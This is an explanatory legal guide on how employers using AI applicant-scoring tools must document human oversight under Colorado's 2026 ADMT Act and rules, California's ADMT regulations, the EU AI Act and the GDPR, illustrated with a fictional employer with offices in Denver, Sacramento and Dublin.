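# Proving Human Oversight of AI Before and During Use: What the Law Asks of Deployers

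## Who a deployer is, which laws apply and when

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override and stop an AI system. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe made it a legal matter when they began to regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Most organisations that use such software bought or licensed it from someone else, but they are still responsible for the decisions, and some laws now require them to keep evidence that a competent person was in charge. The rules vary widely. Colorado repealed its broadest duties in May 2026, before they took effect. The European Union has postponed its own until December 2027, and Singapore relies on voluntary guidance.

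A fictional employer with offices in Denver, Sacramento and Dublin licenses a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. It receives 12,000 applications a year, advances 2,400 and hires 300, so it rejects 11,700, including 9,600 at the first cut. Four recruiters see the scores before deciding. If they share the work equally, each handles 3,000 applications a year, or about 12 every working day, in addition to interviews and other work.

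### Deployers and developers

Colorado's statute on automated decisions, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines a deployer as a person doing business in the state who deploys covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT). ADMT is software that processes personal data to produce an output, such as a score or a ranking, for use in deciding about a person. The statute covers it once the output materially influences a consequential decision, meaning one about access to, or the terms of, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or essential public services. A developer is a person doing business in the state who builds, sells or licenses such a tool, makes a component for it, or deliberately turns other software into one. In the example, the employer is the deployer and the vendor is the developer.

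The EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, also regulates deployers, which it defines as those who use an AI system under their own authority in a professional capacity. It uses the term "provider" where Colorado uses "developer". The two laws differ when an organisation builds its own tool. Colorado does not count a company as a developer if it makes ADMT for internal purposes and does not make it available to outside users. The EU Act treats a company that puts a system into service under its own name as a provider, even when nobody else uses it. If the employer replaced its licensed tool with one written by its own engineers, it would still be only a deployer under Colorado law, but it would become a provider under the EU Act, with a much longer list of duties.

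Colorado's statute protects applicants who live in the state and anyone else whom a Colorado business evaluates for an opportunity there, so it covers a Nevada resident who applies to a Denver office. Insurers and health-care bodies regulated under other laws are exempt from most of the statute in their core business, but when they hire, they have the same duties as other deployers. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the state Department of Law's view that the statute does not bind state and local governments.

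An employer cannot easily pass the deployer's role to its vendor. Under the October draft of the rules, which Mondaq summarises, whoever makes the consequential decision keeps the deployer's duties even if a third party runs the tool. The statute voids any contract clause indemnifying a deployer or developer for its own unlawful discrimination through such a tool, although either may insure against the loss.

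### Having oversight and being able to prove it

Suppose a recruiter opens an application that the tool scored at 41, reads the CV, notices a qualification the tool missed and advances the applicant. The recruiter has exercised oversight, but if the employer's database keeps only the score and the word "advanced", no one can tell from it a year later whether the decision was deliberate or a misclick. An employer can also have policies, training certificates and signatures on file while four recruiters simply approve whatever the tool ranks highest. Proof therefore needs records made at the time of the decision that link a named person to the material they looked at, the version of the tool and the result.

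Colorado requires deployers to keep, for at least three years after each decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The statute's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and notes of changes made to reduce harm, none of which would show that a person had considered an applicant. The rules the Department of Law adopted in November 2026 require more. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that declines a human review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence. The rules also presume, subject to rebuttal, that a score the recruiter saw influenced the decision. Recruiters have little practice at producing such evidence. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter by a recruiting consultant, cannot recall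 anyone in his 20 years in the business asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision on a candidate.

An organisation may have to prove oversight at several points, and a record made for one seldom works for another. Proof for the period before first use must show that someone with authority examined and approved the tool, and only a document written before launch can show that. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires an assessment before use where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Colorado no longer requires one, and deployers there need only give people clear notice of the tool.

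The evidence gathered during each decision concerns one applicant and shows who decided, what material they used, and what power they had to depart from the score. Colorado gives the deployer 30 days after an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. The employer's 11,700 refusals would not all fall under Colorado law, but each one that did would need that explanation if the score had materially influenced it.

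The tool changes over its life. Colorado developers must tell deployers about material updates, and rejected applicants can get the version number on request, so the employer has to know which version scored each applicant.

In an inquiry, a regulator or court wants all of this at once, after the fact. If Colorado's Attorney General thinks a violation can be cured, he must first send the company a notice of violation and give it 60 days to fix the problem. He may skip the notice for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision lapses on 1 January 2030. A company can rewrite its own notices in 60 days, but it can't recover what a recruiter looked at months earlier if nobody recorded it.

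### The instruments and their dates

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Force | Dates | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Statute | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027; a court order holds back enforcement | Attorney General only |
| Colorado ADMT rules (4 CCR 904-6) | Rule | Adopted 19 November 2026; final 20 days after publication | Attorney General only |
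| California ADMT regulations | Rule under the state's consumer privacy statute | Approved 23 September 2025; existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 | California Privacy Protection Agency; Attorney General |
| California SB 947 | Measure of the 2026 session | Confirm enactment before relying on it | Depends on enactment |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended by HB 3773 | Statute | 1 January 2026 | Department of Human Rights; individuals may also bring claims |
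| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 149) | Statute | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| Connecticut CART Act | Statute | First obligations 1 October 2026 | State authorities |
| New York City Local Law 144 | City law | Enforcement since 5 July 2023 | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Directly binding regulation | Bans since 2 February 2025; duties for high-risk hiring tools from 2 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
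| GDPR | Directly binding regulation | 25 May 2018 | National data protection authorities; individuals may also sue |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Frameworks | Voluntary guidance | 2020 (general), 2024 (generative AI), 2026 (AI agents) | None |

Colorado's and California's rules share a start date, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes their thresholds as "vastly different". California's regulations, as quoted in Mondaq's *CCPA Finalizes Rules On Implicit Bias Risks & Cyber Security Audits*, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's statute requires only that the technology materially influence the decision. If four recruiters really weigh each application, the Sacramento office might fall outside California's ADMT rules, while the same recruiters' work for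 Denver would still fall under Colorado's. California's risk assessment requirements are already in effect and may apply to ADMT in significant decisions, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

Employment laws elsewhere differ in what they forbid as well as whom they cover. Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers that they use it. Texas forbids deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate effect alone does not prove intent. New York City requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor for tools that substantially assist or replace a hiring decision. Connecticut's law, the newest, has required employers since 1 October to disclose in their statutory layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*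 (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade news site.

Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes American laws moving away from compulsory audits and towards telling people that a tool is in use. That fits Colorado's change of course and Connecticut's bill as it stood in May. But new laws that omit audits don't remove existing requirements, and an employer with a New York City office still needs its audit.

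### How Colorado replaced its 2024 Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act*, the Act treated a system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Discrimination included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Deployers of high-risk systems also had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year.

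The law faced opposition from the start, including from Governor Polis. Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025) describes the rare signing statement in which he warned legislators of "a complex compliance regime" and urged them to improve the law before it took effect. A task force of lawmakers, civil liberties advocates, business groups and the Attorney General's office failed to agree on changes. An attempt to rewrite the law in a special session in August 2025 also failed, and legislators cut the bill to a single provision that moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

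On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI relied on the First Amendment, the limits on state interference with interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. It mainly argued that the discrimination provisions would force developers to re-engineer their models' outputs to match viewpoints the state preferred.

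After two years of stalemate, Colorado lawmakers introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, the Senate passed it on 7 May, the House passed it on 9 May and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the law firm Proskauer. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that the new Act drops the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures, along with the duty of reasonable care. The Act instead requires notices, explanations after an adverse outcome, correction of data and human review on request. Though narrower in most respects, it has no exemption for small businesses and no safe harbour for companies that follow a recognised risk-management standard, as the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes. Violations carry fines of up to $20,000 each. Existing discrimination law still applies in full,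 and using an automated tool is no defence to it.

Writing the rules took the rest of the year. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page records a first draft on 11 August and a comment period running up to a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Attorney General's Department had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected, fairly, that such a statement is not binding. The legislature gave the Department $46,190 for the first year, based on two-fifths of one additional post, which suggests there will be few early cases.

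The Department adopted the rules on 19 November. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), they still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General, filing with the Secretary of State and publication, and would become final 20 days later. On 3 December Staney still described them as adopted but not final. Davis Polk had written earlier that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the rulemaking is complete. The Act's effective-date clause has no such condition, so a careful employer will rely on the clause.

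### The order in *xAI v. Weiser*

The Act will take effect without an active enforcer. On 27 April 2026, before the replacement was enacted, the parties agreed to halt the case, and a magistrate judge made their agreement an order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Attorney General Phil Weiser from starting an investigation or enforcement action over certain alleged violations of the 2024 Act or of any replacement that the legislature enacted in the same session. The order covers violations "that occurred or may occur on or before 14 days after" the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI has yet to request.

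The order protects violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) correctly reports. Moore & Van Allen describe it only as a delay in enforcement until then. Suppose the employer refuses an applicant on 15 January 2027 and never sends the explanation due on 14 February. If the court rules on 1 March, the protected period ends on 15 March. Under the order, Weiser could not investigate that missing explanation even in April, but he could pursue one that fell due on 20 March.

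It is unclear how long that period will last. xAI must file its motion within 28 days after final adoption of the rules. The deadline is 17 December 2026 if the 28 days run from 19 November, and later if they run from the day the rules become final. Moore & Van Allen caution that xAI may not file at all, and the order sets no fallback date if it doesn't. The company's original argument also fits the new statute poorly, because the statute drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI could still object that mandatory notices are compelled speech, and the order allows it to amend its complaint.

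The order binds only the Attorney General, but he is the Act's only enforcer and the Act creates no private right to sue, so for now nobody can penalise a breach of the Act. The order does not affect claims under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. An applicant who is refused a job in January 2027 and suspects that the score worked against her because of her age can still bring such a claim, and the employer will then want the records that the ADMT Act requires it to keep.

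### Federal pressure on state laws

The lawsuit became part of a wider federal campaign under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025 and which directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. The Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks after the company sued, and Squire Patton Boggs describe this as the first federal attempt under the order to invalidate a state AI law. Legal 500 reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on AI systems whose makers steer outputs towards undisclosed objectives, which also objects to some state restrictions. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had repealed it.

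None of these steps displaces a state statute. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a policy statement explains how an agency interprets its own powers. Displacing Colorado's Act would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Legal 500 likewise notes that the April order temporarily limits enforcement but leaves the statute valid.

### What the EU postponed

In Europe, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The regulation, which came out of a simplification package known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's notice of that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products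 that already need safety approval, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Dublin office therefore has sixteen more months to meet the Act's rules for deployers on oversight, monitoring and logs. It may have longer if the vendor's product is already on the market when the duties begin, because the Act's transitional clause exempts such systems until their design changes significantly.

The postponement did not affect the Act's outright bans, which have applied since February 2025. One of them covers most systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, so adding a vendor's mood analysis to video interviews carries the same legal risk as before. The amending regulation also adds bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

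The GDPR also remains unchanged. It limits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and it requires the prior assessment for high-risk processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission can already ask the Dublin office for that assessment.

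## Deciding whether the law covers a tool, and proving it when it does not

The employer in the example may think that most of these laws do not cover it, because its recruiters see the tool's scores but make every decision themselves. The strength of that argument depends on the office. In Denver, the employer needs evidence to overcome a legal presumption. In Sacramento and Dublin, it has to show that the recruiters' part in the decision is real. Under the EU AI Act, a recruiter's involvement has almost no effect on whether the Act covers a scoring tool.

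| Test | What brings a tool or decision in | What a human reviewer changes | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: material influence | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Can rebut the presumption, one decision at a time | The deployer |
| California: "substantially replace" | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement | Takes the tool outside the ADMT rules if the review meets three conditions | The business, if the regulator disputes its claim |
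| EU AI Act: Annex III and Article 6(3) | The tool's intended use is on the list | Nothing, if the tool profiles people | The provider, in writing, before sale |
| GDPR: Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing | Takes the decision outside Article 22 if the involvement is real | The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data |

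### Colorado's material influence test

According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), Colorado's statute covers a tool only if its output is more than a trivial, or "de minimis", factor in the decision and also influences the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or by constraining the choice. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing for employers, stresses that the definition contains no general exception for human review. An employer whose recruiters check every output still has all of the Act's duties if the output had some influence on the result. The firm expects this to be so in most cases, because otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool. That argument is hard to rebut for an applicant score, because the employer licensed the tool so that four people could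 get through 12,000 applications and would now have to argue that the scores made no real difference.

The Act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review, so a program that copies CVs into a standard form falls outside it. The word "organise" is harder to apply, because under the rules an output may count if it filters, organises or narrows what the decision-maker considers. The line probably falls between sorting applications by date or office, which does not evaluate the applicants, and sorting them by predicted fit, which ranks them.

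### How the presumption works

The adopted rules add a presumption to the statute's definition. Under Rule 6.2, as Staney quotes it, Colorado presumes material influence when a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". Nobody has to show that the recruiter gave the score any weight. The employer's tool meets both conditions for every application because it scores the applicant and the recruiters see the score before deciding.

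Hiding the scores from recruiters does not necessarily take a tool outside the rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists three ways an output may materially influence a decision under the rules: the person responsible reviews it, it shapes the information that person considers, or the deployer uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. If the tool passed only its 2,400 highest scorers to the recruiters and showed them no numbers, it would still shape the information they consider, because it would determine which files they read.

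Under the quoted wording, a recruiter who reads every file, records a decision and only then sees the score has not reviewed the output before or during the decision. Timestamps could prove that order. But the employer would lose most of the time the tool saves, and the presumption would apply again if the recruiter changed a decision after seeing the score.

According to Staney, the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output". The decision-maker must also have had the authority and expertise to conduct that review, and the time reasonably necessary for it. The employer may also show that it "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output".

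For the recruiters, the other information would be the application itself, a work sample or an interview. A CV summary from the same tool would be a weak substitute, because it is also the tool's output. Authority means a recruiter can advance the applicant who scored 41 without asking anyone's permission. The expertise needed depends on the job, so a recruiter who fills warehouse jobs may not be able to judge a tax accountant's file independently.

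The item about inconsistent decisions is less clear. It may refer only to the decision under challenge, which would not help an employer defend a rejection that matched the score. An employer would prefer a wider reading, under which a history of decisions that departed from the scores shows that its recruiters use their own judgment. If the 2,400 people it advanced are exactly the 2,400 with the highest scores, it has no such history, and its database looks the same whether the recruiters agreed with the tool or never opened a file.

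Rule 6.3 applies this to a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's score. Colorado still presumes material influence because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut the presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". Staney contrasts this with a manager who consults only the ranking and picks whoever comes first, which leaves the employer with no rebuttal.

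The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* put these provisions in a different place, and its Rule 6 covered the notices that follow an adverse outcome. Two employment examples in that draft still fit the adopted approach. In one, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. In the other, two people review a tool's recommendation on a promotion. The draft required a notice in both cases.

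### Six minutes or one

Anyone can check the time factor with arithmetic. At six minutes each, 12,000 applications take 1,200 hours, or 300 for each of the four recruiters, which is about 15 per cent of a year of 250 eight-hour days. At one minute each, they take 200 hours, or 50 per recruiter. The standard is the time reasonably necessary for the review, so no figure settles the matter by itself, but six minutes can support a rebuttal and one minute probably can't. In six minutes a recruiter can read a CV, compare it with the job's requirements and write a line of reasons, while one minute allows little more than a glance at the score and the last job title before clicking.

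Average review time can hide how little time rejected applicants get. Suppose the recruiters spend one minute on each of the 9,600 people they reject at the first cut and six minutes on each of the 2,400 they advance. They spend 400 hours in total, an average of two minutes per application, but 240 of those hours go to the people they advance. Rejection triggers the duty to explain, and the people rejected at the first cut got only one minute each. The employer's position is much better for the 2,100 people it interviews and then rejects, because those cases resemble that of the hiring manager in Rule 6.3.

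Staney observes that companies bought these tools to get recruiters through candidates faster, and that in Colorado the speed now counts as evidence. A long review time isn't proof of oversight either, because a log can show that a file stayed open for six minutes but not that anyone read it. To show that, the employer needs a note or some other trace of what the recruiter considered.

Suppose two recruiters each fill a Denver post with the top-ranked candidate. One has notes on the candidate's work sample and interview, and the other opened the list and chose the first name. The scores and results are identical, but the employer can rebut the presumption only for the recruiter with notes. The other recruiter may have had plenty of time and full authority but did not use them.

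Relying on rebuttal for a whole hiring process is risky because the employer must give applicants notice before it uses a covered tool, whereas evidence of independent review accumulates afterwards, one decision at a time. Suppose 4,000 of the applications fall under Colorado law, the employer gives no notice because it expects to rebut the presumption, and its four recruiters review 95 per cent of the files properly. The other 200 applicants should have had a notice, and it is too late to give them one. For a tool that scores every applicant, it is usually safer to accept that the Act covers it. The employer must then send notices and explanations, much of which software can do, and handle requests for correction and review, but it does not have to prove what four recruiters did thousands of times.

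### The dispute over the presumption

Business groups objected to the breadth of the test throughout the rulemaking. In its August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law offered two definitions of a de minimis factor and asked which it should adopt. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for US securities firms, urged it to reject the one that depended only on whether the output's own effect was trivial, because that definition ignored the role of independent human judgment. Both definitions included a rebuttable presumption, as Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, pointed out, and they differed mainly in how hard it would be to rebut. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, wanted a higher threshold and cited California's as a comparison.

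In October the Department chose the version that Byte Back had thought easier for businesses to satisfy. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the result as closer to California's standard, with the rebuttable presumption as one of the important differences. Crenshaw, for the Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the choice but objected to the presumption. In that draft, the presumption applied when the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the output was "consistent with the outcome". He argued that this would cover a trained reviewer who reached the tool's conclusion on independent grounds, so the rule confused correlation with causation and penalised accuracy. He also thought it would remove the incentive to have people review decisions.

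His best argument comes from the statute, which requires that an output "affect the outcome". A recruiter can see a score without being influenced by it, and a rule that treats the two as the same would change the Act's definition. But the presumption is rebuttable, so it leaves the definition unchanged and only settles who has to bring the evidence. His point about incentives is weaker, because a documented independent review rebuts the presumption, and only unrecorded reviews lose their value.

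Crenshaw wanted the Department to drop the trigger and make the rebuttal factors the test itself. The adopted wording seems instead to have widened the trigger. The text that Staney quotes does not require the output and the result to agree, and the hiring example depends on the manager having seen the score. Disagreement now counts as evidence for the employer. Because the presumption arises whether or not the recruiter follows the score, the wording removes the penalty on accurate tools but covers more decisions. It may even tempt employers to have recruiters overrule the tool occasionally, just to have departures on file.

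He also asked for an exemption for tools that apply cut-offs chosen by people, arguing that they exercise no discretion. The October draft treated consistently applied hard cut-offs as one basis for rebuttal. A person could apply a rule such as "no nursing licence, no interview" from the file. But under a rule such as "no interview below a score of 60", the tool's scoring still determines who falls below the cut-off, even if a manager chose the number.

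On the opposite side, EPIC, a privacy advocacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules, and its counsel Kara Williams testified at the October hearing. The practical case for a presumption is that the employer has the files, the timestamps and access to the recruiter, while the rejected applicant has only an email. If the state had to prove that a score influenced a particular recruiter, an employer that kept no records would be the hardest to pursue.

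### California's three-part test

California's higher threshold depends on whether the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

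If the Sacramento recruiters know what the score measures, read the applications and can depart from the ranking, the tool is not ADMT in California. If the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications, the tool is ADMT, because the manager who chose the threshold took no part in the individual decisions. The employer would then owe applicants a notice before use, information about how the tool worked in their case and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. Zweifel-Keegan adds that many systems will fall outside California's rules simply because the underlying privacy statute covers only certain businesses.

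The two states now look for much the same things in a reviewer, who should have competence, independent information and the power to depart from the output. One set of review notes could serve both offices. But California has no presumption, and its three conditions do not mention time. A Sacramento recruiter who spends one minute on each file might still satisfy them on paper, though it would be hard to argue that the recruiter had analysed all the relevant information.

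### The EU's list and its exemption

Under the EU AI Act, whether a tool is high-risk depends first on its purpose. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes hiring tools like the employer's, and a system on that list is high-risk even if a person makes every final decision.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The phrase resembles Colorado's, but here a system qualifies only if it does one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. The Act's recitals give examples such as spotting duplicate applications and improving the language of a finished document.

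Most hiring tools cannot use the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Scoring candidates from 0 to 100 for suitability is profiling. The tool would remain high-risk however carefully the Dublin recruiters read, although careful reading would still matter for the oversight duties that begin in December 2027.

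The vendor has to make this case. The Act requires a provider claiming the exemption to document its assessment before putting the system on the market and to give the assessment to authorities on request. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. A deployer should ask for this assessment when it buys the tool and keep to the use it describes. If the Dublin office licensed an exempt program for finding duplicate applications and adapted it to rank applicants, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system.

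### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies in Dublin, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, including those based on profiling. The regulation's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

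Whether Article 22 covers a tool depends largely on the word "solely". The EU data protection authorities' 2018 *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* warn that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber's checks on drivers. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice went further and applied the article to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily.

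A recruiter who clicks on the top name or rejects everyone at the bottom is therefore a problem under the GDPR as well as under Colorado law. The GDPR has no presumption like Colorado's, but its accountability principle requires the employer to be able to demonstrate compliance. If the employer can't show that its recruiters had a real part in the decisions, it needs one of the legal bases for automated decisions. Consent is a weak basis, because an applicant who wants the job is seldom free to refuse.

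Necessity is more plausible. The guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one open position and may find it practically impossible to identify suitable people without first sifting by machine. The employer here receives 12,000 applications a year for all vacancies across its three offices. At six minutes each, its recruiters could read them in 15 per cent of their working time. That calculation supports a rebuttal in Colorado but undermines a claim of necessity in Ireland.

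The guidelines also advise organisations to use the assessment they carry out before high-risk processing to record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. The employer would write down before launch whether a recruiter reads each file before the first cut or only afterwards.

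## What must be assessed and written down before first use

The Dublin office must have a written assessment before the tool scores its first applicant. The Sacramento office may need one too, with a later deadline if it was using the tool before 2026. The Denver office needs none because Colorado repealed its impact assessment requirement before it took effect, but the employer must still get documents from the vendor and post a notice for applicants there.

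### The GDPR assessment in Dublin

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing begins. Its examples of such processing include the systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, as the basis for decisions that significantly affect them. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Article 35 does not use that word, and the EU authorities' 2018 guidelines conclude that it also covers decisions in which people take part. The Dublin office therefore needs a DPIA even if its recruiters read carefully.

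According to Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template*, a DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals, and set out measures to reduce those risks and demonstrate compliance. Necessity is usually the hard part for a hiring tool, because the employer has to explain why it needs a score for every applicant when its recruiters have time to read the files. It would have an easier case if it scored applicants only for the few vacancies that attract hundreds.

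The employer must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek applicants' views where appropriate. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority then has eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases, so an employer that finishes its DPIA two weeks before launch has not left enough time for consultation. In other cases, the employer keeps the DPIA on file and provides it if the authority asks.

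The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has published an optional draft DPIA template, which Irish businesses can combine with the guide their own authority adopted in 2019. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU has agreed its position on a proposal to simplify data protection law, but Article 35 applies as it stands until that proposal becomes law.

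### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a second assessment, which covers all fundamental rights and not only data protection. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess any high-risk system on the Annex III list before using it, except systems for critical infrastructure. Any deployer must also do this assessment before using a high-risk system to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

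The fictional employer is a private company hiring its own staff, so it does not have to carry out this assessment unless it provides a public service. A public hospital in Dublin that licensed the same tool would have to. If a nurse applied to both and got the same score, only the hospital would have had to consider how that score might affect her rights.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The criticism of scope has some force for recruitment, which the Act lists as high-risk, because most employers are private and generally fall outside Article 27. However, a private employer must still carry out a DPIA, and the vendor must manage risks to fundamental rights.

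The article lists six elements. The hospital might complete them like this:

| Element | What the hospital would write |
|---|---|
| The deployer's process in which it will use the system | Two recruiters see the scores and read every file before they reject anyone |
| Period and frequency of use | Every nursing vacancy during a two-year licence, about 3,000 applications a year |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including nurses who trained abroad and people returning from a career break |
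| Specific risks of harm to them | Lower scores for foreign qualifications and for gaps in employment |
| Human oversight measures, following the instructions for use | Who reads the files, what the vendor advises about low scores, and who may depart from them |
| What happens if a risk materialises, including governance and complaints | Who can suspend the tool, and who answers an applicant's complaint |

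The hospital needs the vendor's instructions to finish the assessment, because it must take the vendor's information into account when it identifies risks, and its oversight measures must follow the instructions for use. Only the hospital can supply the rest, since no vendor knows which hospital recruiters read the files or who handles complaints.

None of the six elements in Article 27 of the AI Act requires the hospital to judge whether it should use the tool at all. A deployer could describe a serious risk and the measures it would take if harm occurred, and then go ahead. Article 35 of the GDPR does require an assessment of necessity and proportionality, and the organisation must consult its regulator if high risk remains. The hospital therefore has to justify using the tool in its DPIA.

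Article 27 is stricter about notification, because the deployer must send its completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without being asked. An exemption exists where an authority has allowed a system onto the market for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

The template is still a draft. The European Commission's AI Office wrote the questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. The Commission asked deployers who wanted to test the draft on one of their own systems to volunteer by 4 December.

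The duty begins with the other high-risk rules on 2 December 2027, but the exemption for systems already on the market will delay many assessments. Cooley explains that the exemption applies by type and model, so a copy sold in 2028 can qualify if the design has not materially changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were exempt until then, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Many of the deployers that must complete the assessment are public bodies, so regulators may receive few completed templates in the first years.

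The Act requires the assessment before first use and sets no yearly renewal, but the deployer must update it when it considers that any of the six elements has changed. If the hospital began to use the tool for consultants as well as nurses, for example, at least the process, the frequency and the affected groups would change. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an assessment it has already made or on one from the provider.

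Since July 2026, the amended article has also let deployers reuse their DPIA, either by referring to its relevant sections or by copying them into the rights assessment. It previously said that the rights assessment "shall complement" the DPIA. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from the Catalan data protection officers' network DPD en xarxa, combines the two assessments. It has separate sections on whether the organisation needs each one, which is sensible because the tests differ.

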